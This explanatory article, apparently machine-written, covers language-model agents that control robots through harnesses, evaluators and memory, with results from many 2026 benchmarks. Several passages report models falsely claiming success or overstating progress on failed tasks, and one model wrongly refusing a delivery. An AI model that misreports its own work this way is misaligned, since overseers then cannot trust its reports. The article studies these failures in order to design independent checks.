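# Self-Regulating AI Agents with Persistent Memory in Robots and Drones

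## What are self-regulating, persistent agents, and how are they connected to robots?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action to take with a tool and reads the result. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a file editor, a web search or a command that moves a robot arm. Ordinary software called the harness, rather than the model, executes these calls and checks them. The harness also supplies the text the model works from and stores any information that has to last. An agent is self-regulating if it checks its own work and stays within set limits. It is persistent if its records outlast a single task and shape later decisions.

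The best-known agents write software and have no body. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as a pair (*F*, *H*), where *F* is a large pretrained model and *H* is its harness. A robot agent is a triple (*F*, *H*, *B*), where *B* is the body through which it perceives and acts. These parts can be in separate places, with the model in a data centre, the harness on a workstation, and only the body where the robot works.

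### One turn of the loop

*How the agent loop works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, follows a small job through several turns. A turn is one round trip of model output, tool execution and returned result. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file (tests are short programs that check whether other code works correctly). In the first turn, the model runs the tests from the command line, and three fail. In the next, it opens the source file and the test file. It then edits the source and runs the tests again, and they all pass. Finally, it replies in plain text without calling a tool, which signals the harness to stop. Larger jobs chain together dozens of tool calls.

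The loop looks almost the same on a robot. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness called Thea and ran it on three robot platforms, with tools for navigation and grasping. Unlike a coding agent, which may request several tool calls in a single turn, Thea allows exactly one, because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict.

### Self-monitoring, bounded operation and memory in software

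Self-monitoring is any process by which a system checks its own state, outputs or results while it runs, and the test suite above is a common example. Without such a check, the model stops when the work looks done and the user has to catch every mistake, according to Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent Claude Code. Users can simply ask the model to run the tests or, for a stricter check, set a goal that a separate evaluator re-checks after every turn. A script can also block the agent from finishing until the tests pass, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. A fresh copy of the model can also review the work, seeing only the changed code and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the change. However, a reviewer prompted to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. Passing tests are better evidence than a favourable review because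 tests run the code.

Bounded operation covers two quite different mechanisms, the first of which is the hard limit. A user can cap the number of turns or the money spent, and a cap of two turns would have halted the test-fixing job before the edit. Permissions work similarly. The harness refuses a forbidden call and returns a rejection message, and the model then tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Hooks, which are scripts the harness runs at fixed points, can alter or block a call before it executes.

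The other mechanism is the operating range, an interval within which some internal variable should stay. Unlike a spending cap, which ends the job, an operating range is meant to keep the job going. The idea comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, restates it for language-model agents. The essential variables *x*(*t*) must remain inside a viable region Ω, and corrective action begins as *x*(*t*) nears the edge. The paper applies this mainly to goals. Over a long session, intermediate results and error messages crowd out the original instruction, so the paper recommends repeating it to the model at intervals. Coding agents already use a simpler version to manage the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. As the window fills, Claude Code summarises the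 older conversation to free up space.

Persistent memory consists mostly of text files. Each Claude Code session starts with an empty context, but it can load instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections. A programmer who keeps typing the same reminder, such as to run the tests before saving changes to the shared project, can add it to the instruction file so that every later session begins with it. The model treats that line as context and may not follow it. If two lines conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic recommends hooks for anything that must hold every time. Similarly, a note that a robot arm should move slowly near people would only be advice unless something outside the model enforced it.

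### The layers of a robot

Robots have had layered controllers for decades. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, starts its history with Rodney Brooks, who organised robot behaviour around constant interaction with the surroundings, without a central model of the world. Skills learned from demonstrations followed in the 2000s, and from about 2015 researchers trained neural networks that turned camera pixels into movement. Those networks led to the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot motions. A VLA is one kind of policy, which is a trained controller that turns observations into movements. The language-model agent is the newest layer and sits on top of the others.

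The paces in the table come from Grid Robotics (2026), in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, except for the bottom row, which is general engineering practice.

| Layer | Work | Usual location | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (language model and harness) | Interprets the request, picks the next call, judges the result | Data centre; on board for smaller models | Seconds to tens of seconds per decision with a frontier model |
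| Policy or VLA | Turns images and an instruction into movement targets | Mostly on board | About 5 to 200 updates a second |
| Body controller | Keeps balance, tracks joint positions, drives wheels | On board | About 50 to 1,000 updates a second |
| Firmware and protective hardware | Regulates motor current, cuts power on a fault | Inside the motor drives and power circuit | Faster still, with no model involved |

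The literature often labels the top three System 2, System 1 and System 0. The planner can call a policy as a tool, send a movement target straight to the body controller, or write a short program that temporarily replaces the policy. In each case the body controller keeps running its own loop, so the robot never depends on the language model to stay upright. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds an event monitor beside the stack, a small, fast program that watches for events such as a shouted command, a collision or a person walking in. The monitor can interrupt the planner, or stop the motion under preset rules without waiting for the planner.

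Which models run on the robot and which run remotely depends largely on the network connection. Google DeepMind (2026) divides its robot models on this basis. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that acts as the agent, is available to developers as a hosted service. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe it as planning multi-step tasks and handing motor execution to any given VLA. A smaller VLA runs on the robot because, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, many robots must work "without network latency or internet connectivity". A planner can also run on the robot. Several open models meant for that role have between 2 and 30 billion parameters, and some come in versions for small computers.

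### "Bring me the cup"

Suppose someone asks a wheeled robot with one arm to bring a cup from the shelf. The planner breaks the request into finding the cup, grasping it, carrying it and handing it over. It first calls a perception tool, and the harness records which object is the cup, where it is and when the camera saw it. If the robot has to drive closer, a hook like those Wang and colleagues built into Thea takes a fresh distance reading and blocks or shortens the move when something is in the way.

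The agent then makes a single call, in effect "pick up cup 2". The policy converts camera images into a stream of targets for the arm and gripper. For each target, the body controller works out what every joint must do, correcting as the arm's weight shifts. The motor drives turn those commands into current, which produces force.

Sensor data travels back up to the planner, and the amount shrinks along the way. The body controller uses most of the joints' position and load readings within milliseconds, then passes up an estimate of the arm's pose and any contact. New images go to the policy. The planner receives much less: some recent images, a status and perhaps a reason for failure, such as the robot being too far from the target to grasp it. The body controller may run hundreds or thousands of cycles while the planner works out the next step.

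So the planner always acts on a slightly outdated summary. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends that the harness track separately whether the cup "was grasped" and whether it "is still held". The first stays true whatever happens next, but the second becomes false if the cup slips on the way to the table.

### Two ways to join a model to a robot

One route is to build the whole stack for a particular machine, as *Introducing Helix 02* describes for Figure's humanoid. Its top network handles language and goals, the middle one produces joint targets for the whole body 200 times a second, and the bottom one controls balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The bottom network, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes,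 using only its own sensors.

These layers are tightly coupled, which makes software-agent designs harder to reuse here. The top network passes its goals down as a list of numbers that only the next network can interpret. A harness can log a call such as "pick up cup 2", compare it with a rule and refuse it, but it can't check those numbers against a rule in the same way.

The other route gives a general model a robot as one more tool. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with several language models on simulated robots and a real four-legged one. How a model was connected to the robot mattered as much as which model was used. When the models had to command a simulated arm's movements directly, the best of them completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks and many completed none. They succeeded far more often when they supervised a VLA, though the pair still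 did worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA could not do by itself.

Newer models have quickly changed this. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, written two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra in a harness matches or exceeds trained policies on several simulated benchmarks. Results still depend heavily on the harness and the test protocol, and Astra's published success rates on one set of 42 tasks range from 22% to 85%. In another comparison, an interface that offered only ready-made skills raised the success rate of an older model, GPT-5.6-Sol, from 11% to 63% but lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%. Many of these tests also pause the simulated world while the model works, whereas a real environment would keep changing.

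The MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argued in September that this second route could spread quickly across existing robots, because a general model in the cloud needs no customisation for each type of robot and its infrastructure already exists. Most robots today run an onboard model that engineers have customised for that type of robot, so each deployment is a separate, deliberate project, built on methods that researchers still disagree about. With a cloud model, a robot may need no new sensors, motors or processors, only a software update that exposes its sensor readings and motor commands to the agent. Isola calls such robots "still far less performant than dedicated solutions". The obstacles he lists are slow responses, doubtful reliability where safety is at stake, and a connection that attackers could exploit.

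In August 2026, Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* introduced a common driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device, that lets any model use laboratory and factory equipment, including robot arms. Anthropic says it cuts the time needed to integrate equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and the robot-arm maker Universal Robots plans to support it. However, equipment without a programming interface cannot connect, as Anthropic's Alek Kemeny told Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*. The model also still needs expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to steer Claude to the conclusion that foaming protein samples were a physical fault and not a software bug.

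Isola's argument seems sound on access but unproven on competence. It also matters for safety, because an engineer who spends months fitting a model to one robot learns what that robot must never do and can build in those limits. When the fitting takes minutes, the limits must come from elsewhere. Anthropic's driver generates a reference file for each device that includes the safety limits it will enforce. Beyond that, safety depends largely on the harness, and therefore on designs that programmers developed for code.

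Those designs are easy to copy. Thea already has an evaluator that runs after every grasp, a failure budget that halts the loop, and a memory file that carries over between sessions. But a design is useful in a robot only if the property that made it useful in software still holds there. Software tests are useful because they take little effort to run and are nearly always right about the behaviour they cover. A spending cap works because the harness tracks the exact sum and because stopping halfway through an edit does little harm, whereas a robot has no undo and may stop while holding a full cup in the air. Notes about a software project stay reliable because the project changes only when someone edits it, and the agent can reopen the files to check. But a cup that was on the shelf yesterday may have moved since without any change to the robot's memory.

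## What does an agent lose when it acts through a robot instead of a computer?

A coding agent works in surroundings that people built for machines to read. It can open a file and read every character. When a command ends, the operating system signals this and returns an exit code, which is zero for success and another number for failure. The agent can work in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where mistakes cannot spread, and it can restore an earlier version of the code if an edit goes wrong. Usually nothing in the project changes while the model is thinking. A robot starts without any of these advantages, and engineers can rebuild only some of them.

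### Two missing signals

Wang and colleagues designed Thea around two of these losses, which they call gaps. One is that the world is less readable to a robot. Software consists of text with stable names, so an agent can search for a function, get back a file path and pass that path to its next tool. A robot instead receives about 30 colour and depth images a second, each showing part of a room from one angle. Nothing in the images identifies the cup in this frame as the cup from a minute ago.

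The agent also loses an easy way to verify the outcome of its actions. A VLA produces a continuous stream of movements with no signal that it has finished, and a closed gripper may be holding a cup or nothing. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw this in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, when they had nine language models control a pair of real robot arms. In one task, the models had to stack bowls with walls so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught the wall or closed on air. The only reliable check was to try lifting the bowl. The stronger models did this consistently, while the weaker ones often misread the gripper and wasted moves regrasping bowls they already held. To verify outcomes, Thea uses a separate evaluator model that judges each grasp from new images.

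Agents that fly drones have a similar problem with ending tasks. In tests from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, small open models navigated well but failed to end the task properly or follow the required protocol.

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent loses exactly two things when it acts through a robot. It no longer automatically receives the state of the world or a verdict on its last action. Robotics has spent decades on the other half of the exchange, the actions the agent sends out. These two gaps seem to cover the information an agent loses, but it also loses the sandbox, the undo and the pause. Those determine how much harm a mistake or delay does, and a harness cannot restore them by measuring the world better.

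### No sandbox, no undo, no pause

A simulator can serve as a sandbox during development, but once a robot is at work, every command it executes has real effects. In Thea, anything that moves the robot therefore has to be a tool, so the harness can check the call before it runs.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* points out that no program can directly set the state of the physical world, so restoring a scene takes physical work. Software has irreversible actions too, such as sending an email, but a coding agent can do most of its work without them. The models that Leet and colleagues tested knocked objects off the table, bumped a safe shut before filling it and squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Such errors make up more of the failures as models improve. The weaker models used up many of their 40 moves on failed grasps, while stronger models usually scored badly because of a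 mistake they could not recover from.

The loss of the pause between actions is easier to measure. When Berman and colleagues had models control simulated legged robots directly, they stopped the simulation between model calls. Real-time control would have needed about 83 decisions a second, but the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Newer models have not closed this gap. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) describes a test in which Astra guided a simulated robot through 30 seconds of movement. This took 250 model calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, about two and three-quarter hours in total, with the simulation paused during every call.

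An arm fixed to a table tolerates delay better because it can hold still while the model thinks, but it then spends most of its time waiting. In one hour-long run in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a robot under Astra's direct control moved for only 2 minutes 40 seconds. In another run, Astra left the movements to a local policy, and the robot moved for just over 9 minutes. Waiting also puts a load on the hardware. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the slowest model that Leet and colleagues tested, occasionally left an arm in a strained position for so long that the arm overheated and the trial ended.

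Many robot policies save time by working out the next movement while the current one is still running. This requires predicting where the robot will be when the current movement ends. According to *Embo-Harness* (2026), frontier models struggle to make this prediction and focus mainly on the immediate movement.

### How much the missing information is worth

In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) tested an agent that controlled a simulated robot but kept most of the conveniences of working in software. An unmodified coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs for a simulated arm on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks. The simulator supplied the exact position of every object and a function that reported success, and the agent could rerun a task any number of times. It completed 84.9% of 120 tasks, and 70.6% when limited to ten attempts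 per task.

Berman and colleagues used 40 tasks from the same set. Their models, which also included Opus 4.5, had to work from camera images and gripper readings and choose each movement themselves. The best of them scored only 5.5%. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to exact state alone. Even with exact state, the agent that Tsui and colleagues tested on another benchmark never inserted a peg into its hole, a task that needs sub-centimetre precision.

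Berman and colleagues tested the value of information more directly by adding different aids to the same set-up. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made little difference to the arm. A cursor that the model could move over the gripper camera's picture, to read off the object and distance at that point, helped much more. It raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. For the four-legged robot, a compass heading in plain text improved every model's results, while most of the visual aids did little. Exact numbers helped the models more than extra pictures did, which is a good reason to describe the world to them in text.

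### A written map of the room

Thea's scene graph is a record of objects and the relations between them that the harness keeps outside the model. Each object has a fixed name, such as cup_2, with a rough position and size, a confidence score, the time the robot last saw it and a stored image. Links record that one object is on, inside or near another, or that the robot is holding it. A drawer's entry also gives its state and known contents.

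New images update the graph's entries for objects the robot can see. The robot's actions also change the graph, but only after the evaluator confirms that they worked. If the robot picks up the cup, the harness marks the cup as held and removes it from the table. If the grasp fails, the entry stays the same. A wrong verdict from the evaluator therefore makes the graph wrong, which affects later decisions that depend on it.

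Before each decision, the harness gives the model a short text summary that lists every known object with its position, confidence and freshness. The model can look up other details when it needs them. If a user asks for the red cup and the summary lists three cups, the model retrieves their stored images, checks the colours and passes the name of the right one to the navigation tool. An object missing from the graph may be out of sight. In one demonstration, a user asked for a power bank that was not in the graph, and the robot found it by searching a cabinet drawer by drawer.

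Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the positions are coarse and that the harness sometimes fails to match a new sighting to an object it has already recorded. The graph can lead the robot to the right cup, but the robot needs a fresh image to tell whether it can grasp the cup from where it stands. In their tests, Thea completed more tasks than the other systems at every level of difficulty, but the tests compared whole systems, so they do not show how much the graph contributed.

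Stronger models may need less of this help over short periods. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 simulated episodes (92.1%) that required memory, for example to count events or keep track of hidden objects. People had scored 90.5% through a different interface. Astra kept the whole episode in its context, which works for a short task at a table but not for months of work in a house.

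### What current models can do with a body

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025) tested language models on a small wheeled robot with ready-made navigation tools, so the models never had to control a joint. It split the job of delivering butter around an office into six tasks and ran each one five times per model. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, while people using the same tools averaged 95%. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained to reason about physical tasks, scored only 27%. No model detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved from the place marked on the map. Grok 4 announced a delivery and started docking at its charger six seconds later, before anyone could confirm taking the butter.

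The samples were small, and at least one good score was luck. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the route-planning task in 60% of its runs, but the models kept choosing targets in a straight line without accounting for walls. After repeated failed attempts, the robot drifted around a corner and close enough to the kitchen to finish. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores are now mainly a historical baseline.

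In their July 2026 tests, Berman and colleagues ran twelve models on simple problems such as balancing a pendulum, then on a simulated arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Four control interfaces let a model choose each force or movement directly, write a Python program to do so, train a controller by trial and error, or supervise a controller that someone had already trained.

Under direct control, newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects with the arm, but they rarely finished a task. Several models wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, even when it could write a program or train a controller.

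When models supervised a trained policy on the robot arm, Mythos Preview, the strongest model, did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on familiar tasks because it overrode the policy too often. Overriding helped on three new tasks that the policy could not do at all, and only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of them. Models using a trained walking policy managed simple navigation but lost track of the robot's position on longer routes. On a real robot dog, no model completed a single lap of the office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the glass until someone stopped the robot.

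Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) had already used the same kind of robot dog. Two teams of staff with no robotics expertise tried to program it to fetch a beach ball, one of them with Claude's help. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 working alone (*Project Fetch*, 2026). It took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team.

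These tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the robot's sensors. Opus 4.7 could also steer the robot behind the ball, but it could not control the ball well enough to push it home. Neither team had managed to program that step, although people steering by hand could do it. Opus 4.7 was fast while it could rely on error messages and quick retries, but it failed once success depended on how a ball rolled.

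GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was a large step forward in direct control. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ranked above all 40 publicly listed trained policies on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.9% of the time with the same interface. Astra's results vary widely between tests.

| Test | Source | Astra alone | Comparison |
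|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, all 42 tasks | Zhang and colleagues | 22.5% | 19.3% for the best trained policy |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | Galbot Team | 26% | 48% when Astra reviewed and corrected a trained policy |
| RoboLab, ten simulated one-armed tasks | Galbot Team | 98% | 92% when Astra corrected a policy, 36% for the policy alone |
| Pick-and-place for a crossword | *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* | 65% | 25% for Claude Fable 5, 50% for a local policy alone |

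Much of the variation comes from the type of task. Astra does well when the hard part is understanding the request. It arranged digits into the largest number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy reached 5%. It does badly when the task requires precise contact. For example, it built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy. A trained policy helps Astra most when its training fits the task. The policy used on RoboLab had no training on those tasks, and Astra did slightly better without it.

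Programs can supply some of the missing precision. *JustRUA* (2026) found that code that computed where to move helped Astra a lot, while ready-made skills that only restated its moves helped little. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Astra could write such code for real robot arms. Leet and colleagues report that it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, though a run could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

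More attempts also help. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reports that Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo with up to ten times the usual step limit, because it noticed failed actions and tried again. Failed attempts do no lasting damage in a simulator, but when Zhang and colleagues moved Astra to real robot arms, it repeatedly issued unsafe commands and damaged hardware. Nobody was hurt, but they halted the tests.

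Leet and colleagues did complete their tests on real arms, with a guard that limited how far an arm could move at once. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at about 48% each, but the score gives credit for partial progress, and full completion was much rarer. The comparison used Google's general Gemini models, not its Gemini Robotics line. The best scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, although a few months of data can't show how long that will last. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three frontier models, including Astra, failed every test task in a harder, simulated benchmark called RoboWorld. On easier tasks, they succeeded less often with robots that had more joints.

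### A wheeled robot on the stairs

While testing Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues found that a model would drive their wheeled robot down stairs. The system prompt in their report mentions that the robot has no arms and carries things on a tray, but not that it has wheels. Once they told the model about the wheels, it began avoiding stairs. The model evidently already had the information that stairs are dangerous for a wheeled robot, but lacked the information that its own body had wheels.

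Sharrock and colleagues conclude that nobody could list every such constraint for a more complex robot. One reason is that constraints usually depend on the place and task as well as the robot. Stairs are dangerous for a small wheeled base, but so are a loose cable, a wet floor or a steep ramp with a full tray. The list grows with every new place and task, even for the same robot. The model may also misapply a listed constraint. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch the butter because it had no arms, although the prompt explained that people would load the tray.

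Thea's embodiment profile is a compromise. It states a small number of stable facts about the body and leaves the model to work out what follows from them:

- the size of the base, the ways it can move and turn, and how far and how high the arms can reach
- the types of sensor and the camera views available to the model
- the positions of the cameras and grippers relative to the centre of the base

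The harness keeps the profile in the model's context for the whole session. To move Thea to another robot, engineers replace the profile and the tools but leave the main loop unchanged. Wang and colleagues did this with a wheeled humanoid, a two-armed mobile robot and a legged humanoid.

A model with the reach of the robot's arms in its context can rule out a shelf that is too high. However, the profile might not have kept the Butter-Bench robot off the stairs. Its movement entry lists what the base can do but not how the base moves, and a wheeled base can drive forward at the top of a staircase as well as anywhere else. The profile would also need to specify that the robot has wheels or needs a level floor.

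A model that has accurate information about its robot body can still misjudge what is in front of it. On the real robot dog, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin, decided the bin was safely off to one side, walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In Butter-Bench, the model often failed to tell stairs from ramps. Once, it did recognise the stairs and moved closer to photograph them as a warning, but it controlled the movement so poorly that the robot went over the edge.

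## Can a robot agent tell whether its own action worked?

A robot agent can check whether its action worked in three ways, all of which are open to kinds of error that a program's exit code is not. The model that chose the action can report whether it worked as part of its ordinary reply. A separate evaluator can judge the result from new images, without access to the model's reasoning, but this takes another model call. A detector trained on normal operation can raise an alarm when the camera images, or signals inside the policy, stop resembling those of successful runs, and it can be small enough to run many times a second.

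### The model's own report

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the results of a hidden program that checked the simulated scene. GPT-6 Astra had the best record on the 25 manipulation tasks, but it still claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34% of its failed attempts with the benchmark's own harness and 27% with Claude Code. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 41 failures, so the ranking is rough.

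Reports made during a task are also too optimistic. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight current models state at every step which parts of a simulated household task were complete, and how confident they were. The simulator sometimes disrupted an action without an error message, for example by making the robot drop what it held. Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22 percentage points. They often counted steps that had changed nothing as progress, and they missed it when completed parts of the task were undone. One model concluded from the robot's empty hand that it had eaten a piece of bread, which was lying in plain view on the floor. Another correctly reported picking up a mop, then missed that the robot had dropped it, and was 99% confident both times.

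Errors in visual perception can't fully explain this, because the models also received the position and available state of each visible object as text. Yang and colleagues suggest that checking gets harder as a task progresses. At the start almost nothing has been done, so a report of no progress is usually right. Later the model has to verify both that the new action worked and that the earlier results still hold. The models' stated confidence was too high overall, but for most of them it was higher on correct judgements than on wrong ones, so a harness could have the model look again when its confidence is low. That would not work with Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose average confidence in its progress reports stayed above 96%.

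Some models have the opposite problem and don't notice that they have finished. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), InternVL3.5-38B brought the simulated world into the required state in 399 episodes but never reported completion in 201 of them. Mostly it kept navigating. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the required state without reporting completion in only four episodes.

Berman and colleagues tested two narrower self-checks on a simulated robot dog. In the turn-correction task, the dog did not complete a turn the model had ordered, and the model had to notice this in the next camera image and send a correction. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher on this task than Opus 4.6. In the drift-detection task, the dog patrolled four waypoints while a hidden error built up in its commands, and the model had to work out that the dog was not going where it was sent. Replacing the forward camera with one behind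 the dog improved drift detection but made turn correction worse for most models.

A model can carry out a self-check and still get it wrong, as happened with the real robot dog that walked into a bin. The harness had drawn a crosshair at the centre of the camera image to help Opus 4.6 judge its heading. This worked well in a corridor, where the model inferred from the corridor drifting left of the crosshair that the robot was facing too far right, and corrected its heading. It then applied the same reasoning to the bin, which appeared left of the crosshair but was directly in front of the dog. Thea's distance check before each movement of the base would not have depended on that reasoning.

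### An evaluator that never reads the reasoning

A hook in Thea's harness calls the evaluator after every manipulation, and the model cannot skip it. With a VLA, the evaluator judges the run after each segment of movement and returns one of three verdicts: in progress, succeeded or failed. A step limit ends runs that would otherwise continue indefinitely. A program written by the model ends by itself, so the evaluator runs once it has finished and only chooses between success and failure.

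The evaluator receives the current camera images and a short description of what the world should look like if the tool call worked. Engineers write that description into the file that defines each tool, and the harness hides it from the model that controls the robot. The evaluator does not see that model's reasoning or its claim of success. Wang and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that models grade their own work unreliably and too favourably.

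Research on software agents supports the choice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce that a task is complete when the database shows it isn't. On one set of app tasks, these false claims made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. Model judges that read the agent's whole record were also misled because they inferred completion from the same surface signals that made the false claims convincing.

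Besides the verdict, Thea's evaluator returns its evidence and a reason for any failure. After one failed grasp, it reported that the bottle was still on the table, that the gripper had closed without lifting it, and that the robot had stopped too far away. The controlling model, rather than the evaluator, chooses the remedy because it has the task context. In this case, the obvious remedy is to move closer.

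Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator, which runs on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, on 90 checkpoints from three robots. There were 30 each from completed actions, actions in progress and failures. Average accuracy was 93.3%. The evaluator recognised every success, but it also accepted two failures and four unfinished actions as successes. Every error was therefore a false success, which either ends an action too early or cancels a retry the robot needed.

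### The arithmetic of retrying

Checking each step helps even though it doesn't make the policy better at any single attempt. Wang and colleagues show why with a short formula. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt at a step works, and α the probability that the evaluator judges an attempt correctly. Each attempt has four possible outcomes.

| | Judged a success | Judged a failure |
|---|---|---|
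| Attempt worked | *p*α: step complete | *p*(1 − α): needless retry |
| Attempt failed | (1 − *p*)(1 − α): failure accepted | (1 − *p*)α: useful retry |

The right-hand column gives the probability of a retry, *r* = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)α. To complete the step on the third attempt, say, the robot must retry twice and then both succeed and receive the correct verdict, which has probability *r*² × *p*α. Adding up the same term for every attempt from the first to the *k*th gives the probability of completing the step:

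*P* = *p*α(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ᵏ⁻¹) = *p*α(1 − *r*ᵏ) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose each attempt works 80% of the time, the evaluator is 93% accurate and the robot can try up to five times. Then *r* = 0.056 + 0.186 = 0.242, and *P* = 0.744 × 0.9992 / 0.758, or about 0.981. A task with five such steps succeeds with probability 0.981⁵, or about 0.91, compared with 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, without checking. These are calculated values, and no robot has run this exact task.

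Each step still fails 1.93% of the time, almost always because the evaluator accepts a failed attempt. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014 on the first attempt and adds up to 1.85% over as many as five attempts. The robot uses all five attempts without an accepted result only 0.08% of the time, so allowing more than five would barely help. The five-step success rate is 0.67 with two attempts per step, 0.85 with three, and 0.91 with either five or an unlimited number. Halving the evaluator's errors would raise it to 0.95.

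The calculation treats the three-way average of 93.3% as the accuracy on finished attempts. Using the measured rates for those attempts (no missed successes, 6.7% of failures accepted) gives 0.92 instead, so the shortcut makes little difference. The small sample matters more, because with two errors in 30, the true rate of accepted failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. At 22%, the five-step figure drops to about 0.77.

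### Judges on unfamiliar robots

Larger tests suggest that 93% is hard to maintain across robots and tasks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of the scores on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as when a peg stops just short of its hole. On assembly tasks with many such contacts, none scored above 0.60.

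When the images were ambiguous, the judges tended to answer "success", the same direction of error as in Thea's test. Longer reasoning did not help, and the judges reasoned longer when they were wrong. Cropping the image to the part that decided the outcome added a little over two points. The 13 judges did not include the strongest models of late 2026 or the one Thea uses. Thea's evaluator also has the advantage of a description written for each tool.

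Extra training doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar settings either. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised detectors with the base models they were built on, and all five did worse. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge on about 52,600 recorded episodes. On new episodes from one model of robot, it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy and an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random failure and a random success in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing.) On robots and laboratories absent from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the base model without the extra training.

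In the formula, these accuracies make a large difference.

| Evaluator accuracy | One step, up to five attempts | Five-step task |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.9997 | 0.998 |

The middle rows are probably too favourable, because the formula assumes that the evaluator is as likely to accept a failure as to reject a success. An evaluator biased towards success accepts more failures than the formula predicts.

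### When a retry is not a fresh start

The formula also assumes that every retry is independent and has the same chance of success. Wang and colleagues call this assumption conservative, arguing that a good harness diagnoses each failure and improves the next attempt. That is plausible if the robot stopped too far from a bottle, but much less so if the failed attempt knocked the bottle over or pushed it out of reach.

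Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how often a failing run can still be saved. They recorded a VLA on simulated tasks, restored the simulation to many points along each run and let the robot continue with small random disturbances. A point counted as recoverable if the robot had at least an even chance of finishing the task in the time left. Of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a recoverable point if the VLA simply continued. The number rose to 34 with a short recovery script as a second option, in which the robot pauses, lets go if necessary and backs away. On a deliberately weakened version of the same VLA, however, the script lowered the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

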